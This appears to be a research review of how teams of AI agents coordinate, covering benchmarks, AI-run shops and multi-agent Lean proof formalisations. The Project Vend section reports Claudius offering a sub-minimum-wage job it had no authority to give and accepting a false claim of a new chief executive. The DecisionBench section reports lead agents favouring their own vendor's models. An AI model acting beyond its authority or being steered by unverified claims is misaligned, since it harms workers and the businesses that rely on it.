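These tests involve short jobs and mostly two agents. Anthropic tested game-building swarms of 10 to 80 agents, which shared a forum and a code repository. As the swarms grew, the share of pull requests merged into the game fell. It fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them.

Anthropic also measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. An agent that works only in its own files scores zero, and one that makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to one. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly kept to their own files, but without this second measure they would have looked like excellent collaborators. Only Sonnet 5 did comparatively well on both measures.

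Both measures are about spatial coordination, and a game can fail to work as a whole even if every change merges cleanly. The finished games didn't show which swarm had coordinated best, because all of them were poor. They did not run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were baffling. Anthropic attributes this to the models' bad taste in games, which better teamwork would not fix. Neither prescribing the types of team nor naming a "CEO" made much difference. A title alone may do little if nobody has the specific job of combining and testing the code, as the lead did in the CooperBench teams.

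Sonnet 5 does not coordinate well in every setting. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether agents would use a shared memory store without being told to. Agents running Sonnet 5 coordinated through it in 2 of 50 trials. The smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 40 of 40, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 50 of 50, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The two Claude models may have differed partly because they ran with different effort settings. In the main study, the models differed mostly in whether they wrote to the store, and much less in whether they read it. The game-building agents had instructions to work together, so Sonnet 5 may coordinate well when asked but rarely do so otherwise.

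### Classifying the failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) was an early attempt to classify such failures. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), it sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. The £81 error could belong to any of these groups. The brief may never have said which part subtracts the discount, or it may have said so and the payment agent ignored what the other agent was doing. In either case, nobody tested a complete purchase.

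Later studies classify in more detail how mistakes go uncorrected. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. It classifies 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and compares them with 500 that ended in a right one.

Mistakes were normal in successful debates too, since 91% of them contained at least one. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The big differences came afterwards. Agents stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. A list of errors drawn only from failures would have overstated the importance of reasoning errors, because it would not have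 shown that they were just as common in successful debates.

Some of this contrast is close to true by definition, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer has failed to correct it. Most of the debates used small or medium-sized open models to answer exam-style questions, so they are weak evidence about dividing up a project. The comparisons between set-ups are more informative. On two sets of questions that require several facts, letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

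None of these classifications measures a coordination gap, because an agent that misreads its brief in a team might have misread it alone. To find the failures that teamwork causes, researchers have to run a single agent on the same tasks and look for the ones it gets right and the team gets wrong.

CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) compared a single GPT-5.5 agent with teams of two on 28 pairs of features. In 7 of the 28 cases, agents that worked in parallel and merged their results broke something the single agent had got right. This never happened when the second agent started from the first one's finished code.

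### What teams cost

Teams also use more computing power. Developers usually measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Each agent needs its own copy of the background, and the agents have to write to each other and summarise results at every handoff. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing code, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

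The extra tokens can improve results. In their main study, Du and colleagues gave ten software projects to a single agent and to a team of eight, using three different models. The single agent completed 8% of the groups of requirements and used 3.4 million tokens per run. The team completed 16%, about twice as much, and used 45.2 million tokens, 13 times as many.

Much of that overhead was avoidable. When ordinary software chose each agent's next action, the team used only 4.3 million tokens and still completed 14%. Adding enforced rules raised its score to 20% and its token use to 7.3 million.

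In a comparison at equal cost, the single agent could spend the team's budget on extra attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds 48% of the time and a team costs three times as much. If the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 86% of the time. In practice, an agent tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly, and someone has to recognise the successful attempt. CooperBench ran a two-agent team twice on each of ten tasks and had a model pick the better result. The team passed five tasks, the same as with a single run. Extra attempts therefore help most on tasks where tests can show which attempt succeeded.

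### Is the comparison fair?

One could object that these experiments take a job suited to one worker and divide it badly, so the losses are the fault of the division rather than the agents. CooperBench chooses features that overlap, and a sensible manager wouldn't ask two programmers to edit the same function at the same time. Its gap therefore overstates what teams would lose on an average piece of work.

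The *CooperAgents* results support this objection. On 14 tasks chosen for their especially heavy overlap, a single agent completed five, as did two agents working one after the other. Two agents working in parallel completed only two. The best method, which completed eight, was to have the first agent leave a test of its feature that the second agent had to keep passing. On another 14 tasks, where the second agent hadn't been breaking the first one's work, the same method reduced the total from nine to eight. These are single runs on small samples, but the order of work seems to matter at least as much as the number of agents.

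But the objection only partly excuses the agents. CooperBench lets pairs redivide the work, so one agent could have sent its assignment to the other and had that agent write both features. In the mazes, an agent could have copied out its map and let its partner find the route. A pair that did this well would score about as well as a single agent. Part of a manager's job is to notice when a task needs only one worker, which most of these pairs failed to do.

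Managers cannot always avoid dividing the work, because some projects are too large for one context window or too urgent for one worker. Results from small tasks understate the benefits of a team, which include more working memory and the ability to work in parallel. They may also understate the costs, since a large project has more connections between its parts.

When the parts are separate, most of the loss disappears. *CooperAgents* reports a small demonstration in which agents working in parallel on two independent features finished almost twice as fast, with both features intact. Anthropic found something similar when it used Mythos Preview to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A swarm of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look found 266 using 27 million.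 About half of the flaws the swarm found were in places the independent agents had not been told to search. Within the same core directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, but only 12 flaws were found by both, so using both methods turned up far more than either would have alone.

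## Can an AI agent run a project by delegating?

CooperBench gave its pairs their assignments, but a manager has to start from a client's goal, decide who does what, and keep the work consistent as the facts and the client's wishes change. Three benchmarks test parts of that job, and a few real shops run by AI agents test it in practice. On the benchmarks, agents scored well on single stages but clearly worse on finished projects, and they seldom gave work to the model best suited to it. The agents running the shops could hire staff and find suppliers, but they struggled with routine tasks such as ordering the right amount of bread.

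### Carrying a project to the end

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 11 projects rebuilt from real professional work with the help of 13 experts. The projects include a refinancing, an IT audit, a set of legal documents and a drug safety report. Each has between 6 and 21 subtasks, for a total of 150. Nearly two thirds of the 661 input files arrive only after work has begun, in 2 to 15 releases per project that bring new evidence or feedback from a simulated client.

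One agent works on each project from start to finish, building on its own earlier files. If it makes a mistake, nobody swaps in a correct version. In the refinancing project, the agent studies the borrower's earnings and permits, proposes loan terms, puts them into a financial model and uses the model to answer lenders' questions. A wrong assumption in the model therefore ends up in the answers. The benchmark tests whether an agent can keep track of a whole project, but not whether it can divide one among workers.

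A separate model graded each subtask when the agent submitted it, and then graded the final package. In a sample of 478 grading decisions, its grades matched those of human experts 93% of the time.

| System | Average subtask score | Final package score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 |
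| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 |

Every system scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package. Claude Opus 5 scored at least 90 on half of its subtasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 36%, but only four of each system's 11 final packages scored 75 or more.

Many of the failures occurred when an agent recorded new information in one file but didn't update the others. In a due diligence project, GLM 5.2 received information that a payment would be 42.5 million yuan, not 48.4 million. It wrote the correct amount in a change note but left the old one in the schedule it used for its calculations. In the IT audit, all seven systems addressed the reviewers' comments directly, but only four also updated the other files those changes affected. These mistakes resemble the £81 error, but a single agent made each of them, so they couldn't have come from a misunderstanding between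 agents.

But the final package is graded on partly different criteria, so the drop in scores doesn't measure lost coherence alone. The systems scored higher on agreement between files (51 to 73 points) than on the quality of individual final files (38 to 66). Some of those files were poor because they were out of date, like the payment schedule. Others may have been harder to write than the average subtask. Grading the same files on the same criteria at both points would separate the two causes.

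### How errors compound

Suppose a project has 15 independent stages and an agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time. The chance that all 15 succeed is 0.95^15, or 46%. At 90% per stage it would be 21%, and at 99% it would be 86%. To finish 95% of such projects without a failed stage, the agent would need to succeed at 99.7% of stages. An agent that looks reliable on single tasks can therefore still fail more than half its projects.

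The 46% can be too low or too high because real stages are not independent. It is too low if failures cluster. In an extreme case, an agent that succeeds at every stage of 95% of projects and fails at every stage of the rest would have a 95% success rate per project as well as per stage. Failures seem to cluster in DeliverBench, where Claude's average subtask score was 51 on the refinancing and 92 on a project to deliver evaluation data.

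Agents can also repair their mistakes. In a fraud investigation, Claude scored zero on the second subtask because it did not submit a required workbook. During the third subtask, it noticed that the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 transactions, from results it had kept. Its final package scored 84, the highest of any system on that project. If an agent fixed half its errors before delivery, its chance of finishing with all 15 stages correct would rise from 46% to 68%.

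New information can make a stage that the agent finished correctly wrong by the end of the project. If each stage also carries a 2% risk that the agent fails to update it, the chance of a fully correct project falls to 34%.

An early mistake that spoils later stages makes a failed project worse. It doesn't change the 46% if 95% is the success rate on correct inputs, because the project already contained a failure. For example, one wrong loan term can spoil the financial model, the committee papers and the letter to lenders, and somebody then has to find and correct all three.

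DeliverBench gives partial credit, so its scores can't confirm any of these percentages, but they hint that project length matters. The final package scored higher than the average subtask in only 8 of the 77 combinations of system and project. Four of those eight came from a futures-trading research project with six subtasks, the minimum in the benchmark. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single short project, whose subject may matter more than its length.

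### Choosing whom to ask

A manager also has to know who is good at what. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models from seven companies. Each model took a turn as the lead agent and could call on any of the other ten by sending a written brief, which was all the helper saw. The lead could also do everything itself. The tasks were research questions, customer-service conversations and sequences of software commands.

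To score the choices, the researchers ran every model on a separate set of tasks and recorded its pass rate on each of seven skills, such as numerical computation. Whenever a lead delegated, a program inferred from the preceding steps which skill was needed and checked whether the lead had picked the model with the highest pass rate for that skill. Leads that knew only the helpers' names were right 14% of the time, while choosing at random among ten helpers would be right about 10% of the time.

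Describing the helpers in the lead's instructions had mixed effects, with scores from 7.5% to 21% depending on how the researchers wrote the descriptions. Leads did best, at 29.5%, when they had to look up a description when they wanted one. A human manager may likewise benefit from reading a colleague's file just before assigning a job, because the details are fresh and relevant.

Better choices made almost no difference to the results, because the leads rarely delegated. Leads that knew only the names delegated on average 0.41 times per research question and 0.02 times per customer-service task, and those that could look up descriptions delegated even less. Their instructions may have discouraged them. All leads were told to prefer fewer tool calls, and those that could look up descriptions were also told not to delegate when the gain was smaller than the cost.

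Gao and colleagues then estimated how well perfect delegation would do:

| Type of task | Actual score | Estimate with perfect delegation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 41% | 68% | 27 |
| Customer service | 70% | 85% | 15 |
| Software commands | 54% | 85% | 31 |

The estimate is generous because it assumes that the lead hands the entire task to the model with the best record on the main skill, that the brief leaves nothing out, and that the handover adds no overhead. If missing context cut helpers' pass rates to 70% of their usual level, the gaps would shrink to between 6 and 19 points.

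The gap is also largest where a weak model fails to use a strong one. MiniMax-M2.5 answered 17% of the research questions correctly and could have reached 80% by passing them all on. Gemini 3.1 Pro already scored 93%, so delegating could hardly have raised its score. A company could get much of this improvement by simply running the stronger model instead. The 15 to 31 points are therefore weak evidence of how well a capable lead divides up a project. Picking a different helper for each step might raise scores by more than the estimate, but Gao and colleagues did not calculate how much more.

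Some lead agents favoured models from their own vendor. GPT-5.5 delegated 52 times and chose OpenAI's only other model in the pool about 19 times, 3.65 times as often as the 5 or so that chance would predict. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose their own vendor's models about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, in much larger samples. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own vendor's models less often than chance would predict. The preference seems specific to particular models, and it could be expensive for a company that pays several vendors and lets a lead agent choose between them.

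### A manager with a team and a client

Masters and colleagues describe management as a game with incomplete information. The game's state consists of the task graph, the workers, the messages so far, the files produced, and the weight the client gives to goals such as cost, speed and quality. The manager sees the graph and the messages, but it may have to inspect a file to learn its contents and ask the client which goals matter most. At each step it can gather information, change the plan, assign a task or send a message.

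The workers act at the same time as the manager, and chance affects how long they take and how good their work is. The manager earns a reward for meeting the client's goals and loses some of it for breaking rules. Each worker can have a separate reward, such as one for finishing its own tasks quickly, so the model allows for the conflicts of interest that Holmstrom studied. If everyone has the same reward, only the problem of coordination remains.

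The researchers turned this into a simulator with 20 workflows, including launching an airline route and negotiating a contract. Workers join and leave during a run, and in many workflows the client changes priorities partway through. GPT-5 managed each workflow five times, with a limit of 100 actions, under three methods. In the first, it reasoned about each action in turn. In the second, it assigned every task at the start and left the workers alone. In the third, it received a random type of action at each step and only filled in the details.

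| Method | Goals achieved (0 to 1) | Keeping to the rules (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasoning step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigning everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

Assigning every task at once involved the least management and achieved the most. It was also faster than managing step by step in 16 of the 20 workflows. Step-by-step managers were slow, averaging 47 simulated hours, often because later tasks had to wait for a human worker. They got 80% of their tasks completed but achieved only 31% of the goals, so much of the completed work was not what the client needed.

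But step-by-step managers followed the rules better, especially in workflows with many documents and checks. A client who cared only about these two scores should prefer step-by-step managers if rule-following got more than about 62% of the weight. Rules might matter that much in a bank's licence application, but probably not in a marketing campaign.

These averages hide large differences between workflows, and GPT-5 is much older than the models in DeliverBench. Still, the results suggest that more planning does not always help.

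### A shop with an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real business with an AI manager. In the first phase, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop on its own in the company's San Francisco office and lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, an AI safety company, used newer models and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. They did not train a model specifically for the job.

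They also added two more agents. One, called Seymour Cash, was the chief executive and set sales targets and approved financial decisions. The other designed and ordered custom merchandise. The business improved a lot. Weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared, and Claudius opened shops in New York and London.

The chief executive probably deserves little credit. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Ide and Talamàs's model would predict little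 benefit from a manager that is a copy of its worker. The merchandise agent helped more, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

Compulsory procedures were among the most useful changes. Claudius had tended to quote low prices and optimistic delivery dates immediately. Requiring it to research both first made its prices higher and its delivery times longer but more realistic. Enforced rules also helped Du and colleagues' coding agents. In the shop, though, new models, tools and instructions arrived over the same months, and the customers grew tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

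Claudius remained easy to fool. Both it and the chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. It also announced that another employee had become the company's chief executive, based on an unsupported claim about a vote. Staff were often trying to trick it, so an ordinary shop might see fewer of these problems. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like the customer's friend, which is a poor basis for setting prices.

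### AI managers with human staff

Andon Labs later opened businesses in which AI agents employ people. According to Fortune (2026), each business has a lead agent and subagents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. The lead agent in San Francisco is Luna, the manager that dismissed the worker who was always late. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

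The dismissal shows that Luna could apply a rule once somebody pointed to it, but had trouble noticing by itself that the rule applied. Under the handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days should have led to a formal warning. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna forgot the handbook, took weeks to act and needed a reminder from Andon Labs.

The workers' accounts differ. One told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes others who found working for an AI "nauseating and disgusting". A few remarks can't establish how AI managers affect effort or morale, but they suggest that motivating people is a separate skill from hiring and scheduling them.

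Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, with a manager called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona started well, arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff, obtaining a permit for outdoor seating and opening accounts with wholesalers. Its daily ordering was much worse. On some days it bought too much bread and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window.

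In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, including setup costs. It had not recovered by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café earned. Even if Mona had ordered perfectly, those days' earnings would have left nothing for coffee, rent or wages.

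### Which of a manager's jobs remain untested

Each of these trials covers some of a manager's work:

| Manager's job | DeliverBench | DecisionBench | Masters and colleagues' simulator | Shops and café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | No, experts did it | Partly | Yes | Not scored |
| Choosing and briefing workers | No | Yes | Yes | Not scored |
| Tracking progress and news | Yes | No | Yes | Only through mistakes |
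| Combining and checking results | Yes | Slightly | Partly | Only through mistakes |
| Motivating people | No | No | No | Not scored |
| Renegotiating scope | No | No | Partly | Not scored |

Renegotiating scope means agreeing with the client to change what the project will deliver. A good manager who sees that the deadline for the discount-code release is impossible might propose launching with percentage discounts only and adding fixed-amount discounts a week later. In DeliverBench, the list of final files is fixed, so an agent gains nothing by suggesting a smaller but better package. In the simulator, the manager can ask the client about trade-offs and remove tasks, but the client is another model and won't lose trust in a manager who has missed two earlier deadlines.

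Motivation is missing for a similar reason. Simulated workers don't resent a dull assignment or put in extra effort for a manager they respect. The shops and the café have real employees, but nobody has published measurements of how hard they work or how long they stay. The Fermat proof involved a larger hierarchy than any of these trials, but a computer could check every piece of that work.

The larger omission is the lack of a comparison with a human manager doing the same job. Professionals took weeks or months to complete the original DeliverBench projects, while the agents averaged between 2 and 10.5 hours, but Liu and colleagues report no scores for the professionals' work. DecisionBench did not have an experienced person choose the helpers. Andon Labs believes a human manager would probably have dismissed the late worker sooner, which is plausible, but this is the company's opinion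 about one case.

The results from the businesses are also hard to interpret without a human comparison. A café with fewer than 10 sales a day may have a bad location or too many competitors, and a human owner might have lost money there too. A fair test would open two similar cafés with the same budget, one managed by a person and the other by an AI, and count the cost of both managers. Ruling out luck would take more than two cafés, so it would be cheaper to start with the simulator or DeliverBench.

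## Which projects do large teams of AI agents already complete?

In mathematics, teams of dozens to thousands of agents have completed some of the largest projects anyone has attempted. Most of these projects formalised proofs, which means rewriting them in a programming language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A formalised proof is far longer than the original because proofs written for people leave out steps that seem obvious. The agents' success with projects of this size suggests that they are not generally bad at coordinating.

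### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents finished a formalisation of the theorem in 11 days, a task mathematicians had expected to take years. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of the main library they built on, and used about 6 billion output tokens.

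The failed early attempts supplied only about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. The people in charge then moved the agents to Prove2Me, an open platform from Columbia University. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform works. Each theorem has its own entry, which states it without a proof. An agent that can't prove a theorem directly can submit a "proof-sketch", which proves it assuming that certain smaller theorems are true. The smaller theorems become new tasks that any agent can take. Once agents have proved them all, the platform marks the larger theorem as proved.

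A proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about high-dimensional cubes, relies on three lemmas and a small connecting result. An agent can prove any of the four without reading the main proof. The dependencies between theorems form a task graph, and an agent that has forgotten the project's status can look up which results still need to be proved.

Separate entries also prevent agents from editing one another's files. In some earlier projects, large swarms edited the same files, and every change passed through a single merge queue. The queue became a bottleneck, as a single manager of a thousand workers would.

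The design also prevents most errors like the £81 one. The platform accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the statement in the entry, and nobody can edit a statement after submission. A similar platform for the discount release could fix the requirement that the payment service receives the price before any discount. If it could check the shop's code as strictly as Lean checks proofs, it would reject a web page that sent £90 for a £100 order.

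A statement can still be false, and then it can't be proved and everything that depends on it is stuck. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, shows that agents usually checked one another's statements before any agent worked on them. On the ninth day, they found a false statement at about 10 a.m., corrected it, and finished that branch of the proof before 1 p.m. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma based on a general argument, and a second agent found a counterexample by working through a specific case.

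The agents were much worse at estimating how long things would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. They expected another step to take weeks, but one agent completed it in 2 hours and 16 minutes. They also underestimated work, as when one agent put a lemma at a few days and another noticed that it depended on a result the team had expected to take months. These errors did little harm because any free agent could take any task that was ready, but they would cause trouble in a project with a launch date and a budget.

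People wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group built Prove2Me, sometimes suggested priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". People also made the biggest management decision of the project, to abandon the first way of working and adopt the task graph. The agents had a published proof to follow and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects.

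### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

The second formalisation, which Martin describes, no longer used Prove2Me or involved the researcher. The lead agent had instructions to split the job among 999 helpers, who were to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Instead of the task graph, the agents used an ordinary SQL database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Such a database can handle a thousand agents writing at once and stop two of them from claiming the same task.

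| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Common record | Task graph | General-purpose database |
| Steering during the run | Occasional priorities from people | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Help in advance | The goal in one line | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence route and 47 proved lemmas |

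The second team was about nine times faster and used a third of the tokens, but it had a newer model and a lot of help. The 60 statements, which were the final theorem and 59 milestones toward it, gave the second team a top-level plan with the boundaries between the parts already fixed. The first team had to work out that plan itself, and some of the statements it wrote turned out to be false. The 47 lemmas came from the first formalisation, so the second team also had less to prove.

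The comparison therefore can't show whether a database works as well as a task graph, or whether a thousand agents are better than fifty. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model the same help and change only the record or the number of agents. The run does show that a thousand agents can stay organised for more than a day without a person directing them. In this case, hardware became an obstacle before coordination did. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this.

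Neither run has a single-agent baseline, and one would be hard to obtain. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second without a pause would need 231 days to write 2 billion tokens. A team that wasted half its tokens on misunderstandings would still finish months earlier. Since a lone agent is not a practical alternative for jobs of this size, it is more useful to ask how much a team wastes.

Bigger teams are not always necessary. Chen and colleagues list a combinatorics textbook that 30,000 agents formalised in 7 days, in 130,000 lines, for about $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents formalised a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty in 13 days, in 151,000 lines, using two consumer subscriptions that cost about $400 in total. The small team had newer models and a better platform, the books differ in difficulty, and subscription prices are not comparable with metered ones. Even so, the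 250-fold difference in cost suggests that most of the 30,000 agents were not essential.

### Symmetry and fluid flow

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that swarms of dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages.

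People did more here than in either Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and credits eight with mathematical work. The agents started from a blueprint with 108 milestones, drawn from 139 papers and books. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the project split these into about 380 smaller tasks.

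The work exposed 34 significant problems in the published record. The most serious was a false key step in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 reports that Axiom repaired the gap with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon by proving a new theorem based on work Solomon published in 1976. A project manager has to notice when the plan itself is wrong, and Lean made this easier because it rejects a false step however respected the source. But the repair still involved people who had spent their careers on the subject.

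| Project | What people supplied | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | The goal, occasional priorities, the switch to a task graph | Wrote, checked and proved about 30,000 statements |
| Fermat, second run | Milestones, definitions, a sketch of the route, some proved lemmas, the lead and helper roles | Divided up the remaining work and proved the milestones |
| Finite simple groups | A blueprint, direction throughout, expert help with the largest gap | Wrote the proof in Lean and exposed errors in the published one |

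In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a much larger team, of 10,000 agents, had solved an open mathematics problem with a $1 million prize in 88 hours. The problem asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth. Mathematicians outside the company had yet to review the paper, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of capitalising on leaked research details. If they are right, people supplied part of the approach in this project too.

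Searching for a new proof may need less coordination than formalising an old one. If a thousand agents each try a different route to a proof, only one has to succeed, whereas the Fermat formalisation needed all 29,500 of its theorems. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, it is more impressive as mathematics than the Fermat formalisation, but probably weaker evidence about how well agents coordinate.

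### Organising a search for proofs

Lattimer and colleagues tested whether organising agents better improves such a search. They gave 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, to systems built on the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents working independently solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organisation that worked in phases solved 18 (78%).

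The phases are meant to let agents check each other's work while still exploring different ideas. Agents that work together tend to settle early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an "idea basin", and then refine it even if it leads nowhere. Pitre and colleagues also found that agreeing too early was common in the failed debates they studied. Agents that work alone keep their ideas separate, but no other agent catches their mistakes. The phased system first explores alternative lines of reasoning, and then has a team check each promising answer. The agents therefore collaborate more on checking, where objections are most useful. They collaborate less on choosing an approach because hearing each other's opinions can narrow the search.

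Measured against the independent agents, the phased organisation has a coordination gap of minus 43 points, the largest advantage for a team in any of these experiments. The sample is small, though, and the phased system solved five more problems than the team of four. Even if it also solved everything that team solved, all five differences would favour the same system by chance about 6% of the time. Larger organisations also tend to use more computing power, which may account for some of the gain.

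In a separate test called ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as several teams. The better arrangement depended on the task, and it scored up to 13 points higher than the other.

### When teams help and when they hurt

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared structures across a wider range of work. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, alone and in teams of up to four, for 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget, so each team member could use less computing than an agent working alone. The table shows average success rates for one agent, for independent agents whose answers a program simply joined, and for teams with a lead agent.

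| Type of work | One agent | Independent agents | Team with a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Teams did far better than one agent on financial analysis and far worse on planning. In the financial tasks, one agent could study a company's filings while another read the news about its regulators and a third looked at its operations. The lead agent then combined what they found. A single agent had to do these jobs one at a time, and tended to run out of budget before it had looked widely enough.

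The planning tasks take place in the building game Minecraft. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a player looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in the right pattern and presses a button. A lead agent assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. Because the job was divided, the agents used up their budget on messages.

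Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower scores once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, because there was less left to gain. This threshold is at best a rule of thumb. Their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in held-out scores, although it picked the best structure for 87% of held-out cases. Some teams also beat a single agent that was above the threshold. On office tasks, one agent scored 63% and teams of peers without a lead scored 66%. GPT-5.5 passed 56% of CooperBench tasks alone, and teams with a lead outscored it. The CooperBench teams did not have to share one agent's budget, however, and the models that Kim and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier.

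A task's structure is a better guide than its difficulty to whether a team of agents will help. The financial and planning tasks were almost equally complex by the researchers' measure, yet using a lead agent raised the average financial score by 81% and halved the average planning score.

### Why formalisation suits large teams

The completed projects have parts that agents can do separately, an automatic check on each part and a common record of what is finished. A Chinese project from earlier in 2026, described in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), shows how separate the parts of a proof can be. Its agents formalised four theorems from the classification of finite simple groups. One part of the work produced a network of 30,298 mathematical statements and definitions, with 186,187 dependencies between them. If every item were connected to every other, as in Brooks's worst case, there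 would be about 459 million dependencies, roughly 2,500 times as many.

Agents can have to wait for one another even when the network of dependencies is sparse. The longest chain of dependencies had 458 steps. If every item took equally long and had to wait for the items it depended on, a team of any size could work at most about 66 times as fast as one agent (30,298 items divided by 458 steps). In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast. The agents still worked in sequence on anything that might affect the whole project.

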